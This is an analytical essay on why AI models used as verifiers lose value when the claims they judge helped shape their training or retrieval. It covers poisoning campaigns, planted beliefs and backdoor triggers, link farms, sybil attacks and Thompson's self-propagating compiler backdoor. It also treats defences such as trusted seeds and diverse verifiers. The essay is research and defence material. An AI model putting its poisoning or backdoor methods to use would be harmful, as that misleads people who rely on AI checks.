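# Using AI systems as verifiers when the thing being verified shaped their training

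## How a verifier comes to depend on what it verifies

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, produce text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage will continue. Many people now use them as verifiers, asking them to judge whether a claim, a text or an action is true or acceptable. Developers do something similar when they have one model check another's output. Such a check is worth less if the author of the claim also wrote some of the text that the verifier learned from or looks up before it answers.

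A company sells a herbal extract and wants people to think that it prevents migraine, though no trial supports this. It pays for two hundred web pages, each worded differently: patient stories, a "review of the evidence", a glossary entry, an article on a site with the word "institute" in its name. A year later, a reader sees the claim, doubts it, and asks a chatbot that was trained on those pages. The chatbot replies that several sources report a benefit. The reader thinks she has a second opinion, but both the claim and the chatbot's answer came from the company.

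Campaigns like this exist. In August 2026 the *Guardian* reported an "effort to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments". Anika Collier Navaroli's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, in Columbia Journalism Review, recounts that the website of a supposed American think tank published a hundred "reports" without bylines in nine days, 73 of them within two days. Together they ran to more than half a million words. According to Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy research organisation, an advertising firm built the site, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. These figures measure the effort put into the campaign and don't show whether it changed any chatbot's answers.

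### From a web page to an answer

Developers train a model on a body of text called its corpus, most of which usually comes from the web. Large AI companies run their own crawlers, programs that visit pages and save copies. Many developers also rely on Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation that crawls the web about once a month and gives the results away. According to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl ran from 2 to 18 June and collected 2.10 billion pages, 479 million of them at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. The foundation announced the archive on 22 June. A new page can therefore be in a public training archive within weeks, though a crawl may miss it.

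Developers then throw much of this away. They drop pages that are in the wrong language, too short, too long, or nearly identical to other pages. A common way to find near-duplicates is to reduce each document to a short fingerprint of its overlapping word sequences and discard documents whose fingerprints almost match. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of French and English models, takes its English web text from a dataset whose makers looked for near-duplicates across all 99 Common Crawl archives then available. *Gaperon* reports that removing them cut the dataset by 80%. This method would reduce two hundred copies of one page about the herbal extract to a handful, but it would keep most of two hundred pages about the extract that were worded differently.

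Some developers also score pages for quality and repeat the best ones. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose developers, led by the Allen Institute for AI, published all of the training data. In the paper's example, the lowest-scoring 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times. Filters of this kind assess language, length, repetition and resemblance to good writing. They do not check statements against the facts, so a polished false article may score higher than a clumsy true one.

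Pretraining comes next, the first and largest stage of training. The model's weights are the numbers inside it that training sets, and whatever the model learns is stored in them. Pretraining adjusts the weights $\theta$ so as to lower the quantity

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{d} n_d \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_{d,t} \mid x_{d,1}, \dots, x_{d,t-1})$$

Here $x_{d,t}$ is the $t$-th token (a word or piece of a word) of document $d$, $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to that token after the ones before it, and $n_d$ is the number of times the developer feeds the document in. The formula has no term for truth, so a false sentence changes the weights in the same way as a true one. An author whose page passes the filters has chosen the $x$'s and, by writing well, may even have raised $n_d$. Everybody else's documents enter the same sum and can offset that author's influence. There are a great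 many documents about migraine, but there may be hardly any about one obscure extract except the company's.

Fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training, turns this text predictor into an assistant. In this round, Olmo 3 first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally learns from scores on its own answers.

Many chatbots also look things up, which is known as retrieval. When a question comes in, the system runs a search and gives the model the question along with the text of some results. The model writes its answer from both, and its weights don't change.

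Training corpora from different developers overlap a good deal. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) notes that three widely used open collections of web text, DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and the web part of Dolma 3, all derive from Common Crawl. The paper pooled them with other sources and removed 11.6% of the tokens as duplicates, most of them shared among the Common Crawl derivatives. A reader who takes her migraine question to a second chatbot may well get an answer from a model trained on the same pages.

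### Three routes from the claim to the verifier

A verifier can get a claim's text from its weights or through retrieval. When it reviews another AI system, it can also depend on that system in a less obvious way, because the system may have helped produce the verifier's training data.

Text used in training affects a model's output only after a delay. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on Common Crawl pages up to October 2025. The paper appeared in April 2026, when even the newest pages were roughly half a year old. The delay can be much longer. Olmo 3, released at the end of 2025, learned from a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia. If an editor had removed a false sentence in April 2023, the model would still have learned from it.

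Such text can also stay in training data after its page is deleted from the web, because developers go on using old archives that contain it. Navaroli's claim that a company "keeps it forever" once its chatbot has taken in published information is too strong as a general rule, since developers refilter their corpora and retire old models, but the Wikipedia example shows how slowly corrections can arrive. The only sure way to remove a claim from a model's weights is to remove the text from the corpus and train again. One training run for the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, and Ettinger and colleagues put its cost at $2.75 million. The leading commercial models cost far more. A developer can instead fine-tune a model to answer one question differently, but the text remains in the corpus, and the next model trained on it may learn the claim again.

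When a model answers from its weights, readers cannot reliably tell from the answer which training documents lie behind it. Cleveland-Stout was referring to this problem when he told the *Guardian*, "You won't be able to fact-check it." Olmo 3 is a partial exception because anyone can search its published training data, but most developers do not publish theirs.

Retrieval is much faster. A page can affect answers as soon as a search engine lists it, often within days. Its influence is also easier to end, because later answers stop drawing on the page once the search engine drops the site or the chatbot's operator blocks it. Readers can sometimes spot the problem if the answer shows its sources, but often it doesn't. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied how Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, replied to users who asked whether a post was true. Only 30.4% of the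 replies named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict with no evidence.

A page written for retrieval may also turn up in next month's crawl, so one campaign can serve both retrieval and training, and marketers have noticed. In *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (2026), the Common Crawl foundation offers them a free guide to staying "visible in the crawl that trains" AI systems. In another post, it urges site owners to make their content accessible to both training and live retrieval. This advice is not dishonest, and a hospital can follow it as easily as the seller of the herbal extract.

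The remaining route requires no outsider, because developers often train a model partly on text that other models wrote, and they also use models to select the text. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, Olmo 3 went through a middle stage on 100 billion tokens, more than half of which its makers label as synthetic. One collection, 5.6% of that stage, consists of mathematical web pages rewritten by Alibaba's Qwen3. Smaller portions consist of reasoning written by Google's Gemini and other models. JoyAI-LLM Flash's developers adapted Qwen models into filters that helped select its web text. If Olmo 3 were made a judge model, a language model that grades or approves another model's output, and used to grade Qwen's mathematics, part of its standard for a good solution would come from Qwen. The effect could be slight, since the middle stage is under 2% of Olmo 3's training text, but it could also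 be larger than that share suggests, because developers reserve this stage for the abilities they most want to strengthen.

This dependence develops as fast as the developer works and lasts as long as anything else the model learned in training. It can also pass to the model's successor if the successor is trained on the model's output. Fixing it is simple in one respect, because the developer controls the data and can choose a verifier with a different training history. But the developer first has to know that verifier's history, and makers of commercial models seldom publish it.

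### Planting and accident

Poisoning means adding text to a corpus to change how a model trained on it behaves. The word is better reserved for training. Journalists often use it for misleading pages that a chatbot only retrieves, but that problem has very different remedies.

A poisoner can try to create a backdoor or a planted belief. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt, the text the model receives, contains a chosen trigger. For instance, documents in the corpus might teach a model to call any computer code safe if the code contains a certain odd comment. A planted belief is a false claim that the model asserts or acts on without any trigger, because of text it was trained on, as when everyone who asks about the herbal extract gets the same wrong answer.

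To exploit a backdoor, an attacker must get the trigger into somebody else's prompt. This is not hard when the model is a verifier, because the party under review writes part of what it reads. An auditor who asks ordinary questions won't see the backdoor, because the verifier answers normally without the trigger. A planted belief is easier to see, but an auditor will recognise it as false only if they already know the truth from another source.

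Much of the text that spoils a check gets into the corpus without anyone planning it. Some is planted deliberately, either as propaganda, such as the output of the Pravda network of pro-Kremlin news sites, or as an experiment, such as bixonimania, a disease invented to see whether chatbots would describe it as real. But jokes that readers took seriously and honest mistakes that other sites copied have the same effect on the weights. The seller of the extract may sincerely believe in it. In each case, the verifier's agreement comes from the claim's own text, whatever the author intended.

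The best-documented accidental dependence involves benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions developers use to test models. People post the questions online and crawlers collect them, so models can train on some of the questions they are later tested on. *MobileLLM-R2* removed every document that shared a run of 13 tokens with an item from its 20 benchmarks or other test sets. This removed 2.3 million documents, or 0.4% of the tokens in its data pool. The count is rough, because a shared run can be a harmless quotation and the search misses reworded questions. The same method can't find the false claims in a corpus, because nobody has a list of them to search for.

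### How many people check things this way

A large minority of the public asks chatbots about facts. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports on a survey in nine countries, in which 57% of respondents had seen AI-written answers or summaries in the previous week. In the six countries with earlier data, 18% had used AI to answer factual questions. Across all nine countries, 75% of those who used it this way trusted the answers. Yet only 21% said they use AI because it gives them more reliable information than other sources, and the main attraction was speed and ease.

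Some people ask chatbots outright for a verdict. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news and what it means for journalism* (2026), 10% of respondents worldwide use chatbots for news each week, and a third of these users ask them to assess how reliable a news source is. Requests on X are public, so researchers can count them. *@Grok Is This True?* counted more than 1.5 million fact-checking requests in English to Grok and Perplexity, a rival chatbot, between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all users' exchanges with the two bots. Wack and Warren took a 10% sample of posts to Grok containing phrases such as "is this true" from January and February 2026. The sample contained 47,899 posts, which implies a total of nearly half a million. About a quarter were rhetorical or contained no real question.

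Professional fact-checkers use the same tools. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) draws on 141 organisations in 71 countries. AI was built into the workflows of 53.3% of them, and 5.1% did not use it at all, down from 20% a year earlier. The most common use, at 77.4%, was research and information gathering. This is separate from reaching a verdict, and most of the organisations expect AI to keep a supporting role. But a fact-checker who finds her sources through a model will tend to find what the model's search brings up. Fact-checkers can also influence models, because 62.8% of the organisations let AI crawlers copy their articles, and their corrections can then enter the same corpora as the claims they correct.

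The figures for developers are weaker. They come from *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by LangChain, which sells tools for building AI agents (programs in which a model carries out multi-step tasks). The survey gathered 1,340 responses in November and December 2025. It found that 53.3% of organisations used judge models and 59.8% used human review, apparently counting only those that evaluate their agents. Respondents chose to answer a vendor's public survey, and 63% of them work in technology, so judge models are probably less common among all companies that build on language models.

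## Theory: what a check is worth when its sources are not independent

In section 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein compares checking a remembered train time against a mental picture of the timetable to buying several more copies of the same newspaper to confirm a doubtful headline. If the picture comes from the same memory, it can't confirm the memory. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* highlights the passage's principle that "justification consists in appealing to something independent".

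The reader with the migraine question is a little better off than the man with the newspapers, because the company's pages may not have been in the chatbot's training data, or other text may have outweighed them. Her second opinion is therefore worth something, and we can use probability theory to calculate how much.

### The value of one approval

Forensic scientists rate a piece of evidence by its likelihood ratio. Fenton and Neil (2021), in *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence*, define this as the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the prior odds on the hypothesis by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the evidence, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

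Suppose that a verifier approves true claims with probability $a$ and ordinary false claims with probability $b$. With probability $c$, someone has planted a false claim in the verifier's sources, and the verifier is then certain to approve it. (If planting sometimes fails, $c$ is the chance that somebody tries and succeeds. Accidents count too.) A false claim can thus win approval through planting, with probability $c$, or through an ordinary error, with probability $(1-c)b$. The likelihood ratio of an approval is

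$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{a}{(1-c)\,b + c}$$

In this example, a verifier has $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.05$, and a reader initially gives the claim a 10% chance of being true.

| Chance of planting, $c$ | Likelihood ratio of an approval | Reader's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 68% |
| 0.01 | 16 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.95 | just under 10% |

In the last row, approval counts very slightly against the claim, because the verifier rejects one in twenty true claims but never rejects a planted one.

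Making the verifier more accurate helps much less when some false claims are planted. Raising $a$ to 0.999 and cutting $b$ to 0.001 increases the ratio from 19 to 999 without planting, but only from 6.6 to 9.9 at $c = 0.1$. Once $b$ is well below $c$, nearly all the false claims the verifier accepts are planted, and reducing ordinary errors further does not reduce their number.

The same formula applies to DNA evidence, with the chance of a coincidental match in place of $b$ and the chance that the laboratory wrongly reports a match in place of $c$. Some experts had testified that false positives were impossible in DNA testing, and they rated a match by the tiny chance that an unrelated person would share the profile. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken argued in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence* that even a small probability of a false positive can matter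 a great deal. If the chance of coincidence is one in a billion and the chance of laboratory error is one in a thousand, the reported match has a ratio of about a thousand, instead of the billion it would have if the laboratory made no errors.

Rejections lose less of their value than approvals do, because planting in this model only pushes the verifier towards approval. At $c = 0.1$, the example verifier rejects 5% of true claims and 85.5% of false ones, so a rejection counts about 17 to 1 against the claim, compared with 19 to 1 if nobody plants anything. A company that wanted to discredit a rival's true claim would plant refutations instead, and rejections would then lose their value.

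### What more verifiers add

A reader who distrusts one chatbot may ask three. If each verifier's sources are planted independently of the others', the ratios multiply. If one campaign reaches all of them or none, and their ordinary errors stay independent, the ratio for $n$ unanimous approvals is

$$\mathrm{LR}_n = \frac{a^n}{(1-c)\,b^n + c}$$

With the same $a$ and $b$, and $c = 0.1$, the two cases come apart quickly.

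| Verifiers, all approving | Planting strikes each independently | Planting strikes all together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 43 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 281 | 8.6 |
| 10 | about 146 million | 6.0 |

With shared planting, the ratio is at most $1/c$, which is 10 here, for any number of verifiers, however accurate they are and however their ordinary errors are related. The ratio is the probability that every verifier approves if the claim is true, which is at most 1, divided by the same probability if the claim is false, which is at least $c$ because planting alone is enough to make every verifier approve. To get a higher ratio, a reader needs a verifier that the campaign might have missed.

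The third verifier in the table lowers the ratio slightly. Three verifiers that each approve 95% of true claims will all approve a true claim only 86% of the time, but will all approve a planted claim every time. By the forty-fifth verifier, unanimity has become weak evidence against the claim. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed this effect in *Too good to be true*, using archaeological evidence, legal evidence and tests of whether a large number is prime. They found that even a low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to reach. Some analyses of the prime-number tests used in cryptography had underestimated the false-negative rate by a factor of up to $2^{80}$.

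In this model, a split vote can be stronger evidence for a claim than a unanimous one. Two approvals and one rejection have a ratio of 21, against 8.6 for three approvals, because the rejection rules out planting. This result is not reliable in practice, because it depends on the assumption that a planted claim fools every verifier it reaches. If a planted claim instead fools each verifier independently 90% of the time, the ratio for the split vote drops to 4.4 and the ratio for three approvals rises to about 12.

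Real verifiers are likely to fall between the two columns, since their corpora overlap without being identical. Suppose that each of three verifiers still has a 10% chance of having been planted, but only a 2% chance comes from a campaign that reaches all three, and the rest of the risk is independent for each verifier. Three approvals are then worth about 39, compared with 281 when planting is fully independent. This is more than four times their value under fully shared planting, although each verifier is just as likely to have been planted. For somebody choosing a panel of verifiers, the important quantity is therefore the shared part of $c$. Studies of how often AI models make the same mistakes give some evidence about it.

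### Why a test score does not give c

Developers usually report a verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions. Such a test can give good estimates of $a$ and $b$ but almost no information about $c$.

Suppose campaigners have planted 100 of the million false claims that people might want to check. A random test set of 1,000 false claims has less than a one in ten chance of containing even one planted claim, and a single one would move the measured error rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The developer correctly reports that the verifier approves about 5% of false claims. But readers ask about the claims they come across, and campaigners work to make sure they come across the planted ones. If a tenth of the false claims that readers bring to the verifier come from those campaigns, then $c$ is 0.1 for the readers but 0.0001 for the test, and a larger random test would only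 estimate the 0.0001 more precisely.

Drawing the test questions from real users' queries would get closer to the right figure. But the testers would need an answer key, and if they compiled it from the same web pages, they would mark approval of a planted claim as correct. An adversary can also react by trying several claims against public chatbots, dropping the ones that fail and promoting the one that works. The past success rate of all planted claims then underestimates the success rate of the one the public sees.

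A sensible value of $c$ therefore depends on the claim. Hardly anyone gains by misstating the boiling point of water, and a planted page about it would be one among an enormous number of others. The seller of the herbal extract profits from the claim about it, and very little else has been written on the subject. A reader can weigh who profits from a claim and how much other text covers it without knowing how the chatbot works.

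### Corrupted examples and average error

Learning theory has a well-known result on how much deliberate corruption a learner can withstand. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner that receives examples of a hidden rule, each labelled as fitting the rule or not, and must find a rule whose error on further examples stays below some target $\varepsilon$. With probability $\beta$, an adversary replaces an example with anything it likes. The adversary knows the hidden rule and the learner's internal state, and it has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee success unless

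$$\beta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For 90% accuracy, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, so the adversary must control less than about 9% of the examples. This limit holds regardless of the amount of data or the algorithm used.

The proof compares two worlds. In the first, statement $u$ is true and statement $w$ is false, and in the second their truth values are swapped. In both worlds, the true statement makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the genuine positive examples, and the false one makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the genuine negative examples. The adversary in the first world uses every corrupted example to present $w$ as true or $u$ as false, and the adversary in the second does the reverse. When $\beta$ equals $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, the corrupted examples are exactly as common as the genuine examples they contradict. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one positive example in eleven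 presents $u$ as true and one in eleven presents $w$ as true in both worlds. The learner can't tell the worlds apart, so it can only guess, and a wrong guess gives it an error of at least $\varepsilon$.

Random mistakes do far less damage than malicious ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes the standard benign model, in which each label flips independently with a probability below one half. For many kinds of rule, learners can tolerate flip rates close to one half, because with enough examples the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones everywhere. An adversary doesn't spread its errors evenly. In nasty noise, a harsher model than malicious noise, the adversary also chooses which genuine examples to corrupt. A web publisher can add pages but usually can't alter other people's, so malicious noise is the closer match for web data, except on sites such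 as Wikipedia that anyone can edit.

The limit appears to leave room for a very accurate verifier trained on the web. Two hundred pages about the herbal extract would be about one in ten million of the pages in a single monthly Common Crawl archive. Kearns and Li also show that, given enough examples, a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements will very probably meet its target if $\beta$ is below $\varepsilon/4$. With $\beta$ at one in ten million, such a learner could in principle keep its error below about one in 2.5 million.

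That guarantee covers only average error. Kearns and Li remark that a learner may "ignore" very unlikely examples, since these add a negligible amount to its error. Questions about one obscure extract are such examples. If they make up fewer than one in 2.5 million questions, a verifier could answer all of them wrongly and still meet the guarantee. The theorem therefore doesn't protect a single targeted claim.

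The two-worlds argument becomes discouraging when applied only to the text about the extract. Say the company wrote 200 of the 205 pages that mention it. Then 98% of the relevant text is corrupted, and the pages could easily be much the same in a world where the extract works as in this one. Language models learn from far more than labelled examples, so general knowledge of medicine might make a model doubt a miracle cure, but it gives the model no reason to doubt a claim that fits well with it. Whether a model can check a claim therefore depends on how much of the text bearing on that claim the adversary wrote, and the adversary's share of the whole corpus is a poor guide to that.

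Another of their results concerns learners that see only positive examples. For rules that join conditions with "and" over $n$ yes-or-no features, the share of corrupted examples such a learner can tolerate is below $\varepsilon/(n-1)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target error rate. With 21 features and a 10% target, that is 0.5%. The web is similarly lopsided on obscure subjects. Sellers publish pages saying that their product works, but few other people have heard of it, so hardly anyone publishes a page saying that it doesn't. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that published negative results are more useful to a verifier than their number indicates.

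### Fake identities and a fixed starting point

A developer might respond by trusting some authors more than others, but on an open network one person can pose as many authors. Computer scientists call these fake identities sybils. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) asked which reputation systems can withstand them.

A reputation system scores the participants in a network, where an arrow from one participant to another means that the first trusts the second. The system is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of arrows, not on the participants' names. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric system can always prevent participants from climbing the ranking by adding sybils (fake identities). Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version that holds even if the attacker may add only one extra identity.

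A symmetric system fails when an attacker can add many sybils. The attacker can use them to build a complete copy of the honest network, including a double of its most respected member. Because the system scores members only by the pattern of the network, and both halves have the same pattern, it must give the double the same score as the original, which leaves the attacker in control of one of the two most respected identities.

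PageRank, the link-counting method behind Google's early search engine, is symmetric and easy to exploit. It scores a page by how often an imaginary surfer lands there while following random links and occasionally jumping to a random page. A page can raise its score by linking only to a second page that links straight back, which keeps the surfer moving between the two. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008) report in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* that this trick often multiplies a page's score by three or four.

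Systems that measure trust outwards from a fixed, trusted participant escape the theorem, because their scores depend on who that participant is. One of them scores participants by the maximum flow of trust that can reach them from the trusted source. An attacker can create any number of links among its sybils, but no more trust reaches them than honest participants pass to the attacker. According to Loiseau, this stops attackers from raising their own scores with sybils, and another system, PathRank, also stops them from climbing the ranking. Hopcroft and Sheldon use a different method and reach a similar conclusion. In their system, sybils help only by catching the surfer when it jumps, so a system that always sends the surfer back to a fixed set of trusted pages is immune. TrustRank applied this idea to web search.

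The theorem is about scores in a network of trust, not a training corpus, but ordinary pretraining shares the weakness it exposes. The training formula has no term for who wrote a document, so if a hospital and a sham institute swapped names and the texts stayed the same, the result would be the same. Quality filters don't restore the difference if they score only a page's style and form, because the institute can copy those. In practice copying costs money, and some signals, such as years of links from real universities, cost more to copy than others. Hopcroft and Sheldon call Cheng and Friedman's standard "very strong", since it forbids any gain at all, but a developer may be content to make planting documents expensive.

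Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that under maximum flow no sybil gains a higher score than its creator, yet a large group of sybils can still profit without limit because each collects a modest score. Two hundred barely credible pages could add up in the same way in a verifier that reads many pages at once and counts how many agree. The verifier would have to cap the total trust it gives the group, as though all the pages had one author.

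A fixed starting point also has drawbacks. Somebody has to choose it, and honest newcomers have no trust until a trusted source links to them. The method limits who can influence the verifier but doesn't test whether a statement is true, so a trusted source's mistakes are trusted too. It would still be a great improvement for the migraine claim, because a verifier that started from clinical trial registries would find no trial of the extract, and the company could not change that by publishing more pages.

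### A compiler that corrupts its successors

Some verifiers depend on another AI system because it helped produce their training data. Compilers, the programs that translate source code into code a computer can run, had a version of this problem forty years ago. Developers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles and use the old version to translate the new one.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) begins with a program that prints its own source code, to show that a program can reproduce itself along with any extra code it carries. It then explains how a compiler can learn something that its source code no longer contains. To teach it the symbol for a vertical tab, a programmer writes the tab's code number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it once. After that, the source can define the symbol in terms of itself, because the executable already holds the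 number. Thompson's word for teaching the compiler this way is "train."

Thompson altered a compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would open any account. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both alterations into the new executable. He could then delete them from the source, and every later compiler built with the corrupted one would still be corrupted, "with no trace in source anywhere". Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force review of an earlier operating system. He concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a user from untrusted code.

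For some time people assumed that the attack had no answer. Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)*, supplies one that needs a second compiler from elsewhere. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was built from its own source, the test has three steps:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result behaves as the source prescribes, though its bits differ from the suspect's, because the two compilers translate differently.
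2. Use that result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the new executable with the suspect one, bit for bit.

If both executables come from faithful translations of the same source, they must be identical, so Thompson's alterations would show up as a difference. David A. Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one he had corrupted on purpose. The second compiler can have flaws or even be corrupted, as long as it doesn't carry a matching alteration. The defender can pick it after the attack, so the attacker would have to have corrupted every compiler the defender might choose.

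The test requires the suspect compiler's source code, and compilation has to give the same output every time for the same input. Passing the test only establishes that the executable matches the source, so somebody still has to read the source. Wheeler mentions a 2016 discovery that a Microsoft compiler was quietly adding code that reported on users, which the test would not normally catch.

Language models meet these conditions poorly. Two developers who train on the same documents will not end up with the same weights, so a comparison has to rely on the models' answers, which often differ even when neither model has been tampered with. With enough control over randomness, an outsider could perhaps repeat a developer's training run and compare the weights exactly, though few could afford to. A match would prove only that the weights came from the published corpus, which would still contain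 the text that planted the belief. Thompson's alteration was dangerous because it no longer appeared in the source code. The company's two hundred pages are still in the corpus, but they are dangerous because it is too large for anyone to read. A closer parallel to Thompson's attack is a model that filters or rewrites its successor's training text, since a leaning in the old model could then shape the new one without any single page looking wrong. But such a leaning might fade over generations, because training, unlike Thompson's program, doesn't copy exactly.

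Wheeler's rule for choosing the second compiler carries over to AI verifiers better than his test does. A defender who picks a verifier after the claim has appeared, and picks it for its different history, reduces the part of $c$ that the verifiers share. Voting among separately trained models follows the rule only to the extent that their corpora differ. Using a model whose corpus was complete before the company published its first page follows it more strictly. As long as that model answers without searching the web, $c$ is zero for this campaign. The model may well have no information about the extract, and it is then useful to the reader only if it says so instead of guessing.

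## Case reports from web search: ranking pages by what their authors wrote

Search engines had this problem long before chatbots did. Many people take a high position in search results as a sign that a page is trustworthy, although a search engine doesn't judge whether claims are true. It ranks pages using material that their owners can write, the simplest being the text of the page itself. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) describes how a pornography site could add thousands of unrelated keywords to its home page, in a colour that hid them from human readers, to attract people searching for something else.

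### PageRank and link farms

Links from other people's pages look like better evidence, because a page's owner can't simply type them in. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) proposed using them to rate pages "objectively and mechanically". A link counts for more if it comes from a page with a high score, and a page with several links divides its score among them. The score of page $p$ is

$$r(p) = \alpha \sum_{q \to p} \frac{r(q)}{\omega(q)} + \frac{1-\alpha}{N}$$

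The sum runs over the pages $q$ that link to $p$, $\omega(q)$ is the number of links on page $q$, $N$ is the number of pages on the web, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.85. The last term is a small amount that every page gets, even if no other page links to it.

An example web has four pages about migraine, published by a hospital, a clinical trial registry, a patient who blogs, and a company that sells a herbal extract. The hospital and the registry link to each other. The blog and the company each link to the hospital, but no page links to them. Every page starts with a score of 0.25. In each round, every page passes 85% of its score to the pages it links to and receives a fixed 0.0375. The scores rise and fall at first, then settle.

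| Page | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Settled | Settled, after the company adds three pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.25 | 0.675 | 0.314 | 0.480 | 0.208 |
| Registry | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.611 | 0.445 | 0.199 |
| Blog | 0.25 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| Company | 0.25 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.274 |
| Each added page | – | – | – | – | 0.099 |

For the last column, the company has added three pages that link only to its main page, and has replaced the main page's link to the hospital with links to those three. The main page rises from joint last to first, although nobody outside the company has changed anything. Each new page adds its own allowance, and the loop of links keeps the score within the company's site.

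Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, call such a group of pages a spam farm. They proved that no other arrangement of $k$ helper pages gives the target page a higher score. If no outside links lead in, that score is

$$\frac{\alpha k + 1}{(1+\alpha)N}$$

With 200 helpers, the target page's score is about 92 times $1/N$, the average score on a web where every page links somewhere. Two spammers who each have 200 helpers can raise both their targets from 92 to 171 times the average by linking the targets to each other instead of back to the helpers. The farms' combined score stays the same, but less of it goes to the helpers, whose rank doesn't matter.

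Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina wrote that spammers were already using all of these techniques widely. The trade blog Search Engine Roundtable thought they were out of date. According to its *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques*, good link spammers no longer linked their pages to one another and just collected links from as many pages as possible. A farm without internal links scores lower, but it is presumably harder to recognise.

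### Trust from hand-picked pages, and its cost

A farm works because PageRank gives a page that the company made this morning the same allowance as a hospital's page. PageRank is symmetric in the sense of Cheng and Friedman's theorem on fake identities. TrustRank, proposed by Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, gives the allowance only to pages that a person has checked. Suppose the hospital is the only checked page in the example. It gets the whole allowance of 0.15, which then spreads along links, and the scores settle at 0.54 for the hospital and 0.46 for the registry. The company gets nothing, however many helpers it adds, because no trusted page links to it, but the honest blog gets nothing for the same reason.

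Gyöngyi and colleagues tried the method on 31 million websites that AltaVista, a search engine of the time, had indexed by August 2003. They looked for starting points among sites from which a reader could reach much of the web. Many of the best-connected sites were spam, because some spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large public catalogue of websites, to make their own sites look useful. After dropping sites that no major directory listed, they examined 1,250 by hand and kept 178, each belonging to an identifiable body such as a government office, a university or a company.

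To measure the result, they sorted the sites by score into twenty levels, with 86 sites in the top level and 5 million in the bottom one, and sampled 50 from each. Gyöngyi judged the sample after watching professional spam hunters work. Almost a fifth of the usable sites from PageRank's second-highest level were spam, while TrustRank's top five levels had virtually none.

Further down, the gain was much smaller. In the sample, 86% of the sites in the top ten levels were good, compared with 82% overall, and a search engine that accepted only those levels would have shut out 45% of the good sites. The heaviest loss was among the 13.2 million sites, 43% of the total, that no other site linked to. They all received zero trust, so the method couldn't tell good from bad among them. Gyöngyi and colleagues didn't think this critical, because such sites ranked low in search results anyway. That is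 reasonable for popular subjects, which many other pages cover, but the only honest page about an obscure claim may well be on one of those 13.2 million sites.

Spammers had ways around TrustRank too. They could post links to spam on unmoderated message boards that trusted sites linked to. They could also build what the paper calls a honey pot, a set of useful pages, such as copies of software manuals, with hidden links to spam. Honest people would link to the manuals, and the hidden links would pass trust on to the spam.

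### Googlebombs and data voids

If many sites link to a page with the same phrase, a search engine may also treat that phrase as a description of the page, even if the page never uses it. In 2005 the top Google result for "failure" and for "miserable failure" was the White House's official biography of President George W. Bush. In *Googlebombing 'failure'* (2005), Marissa Mayer, then a director at Google, explained that a number of webmasters had linked to the biography with those words. She wrote that the company didn't condone the practice but was reluctant to alter results by hand.

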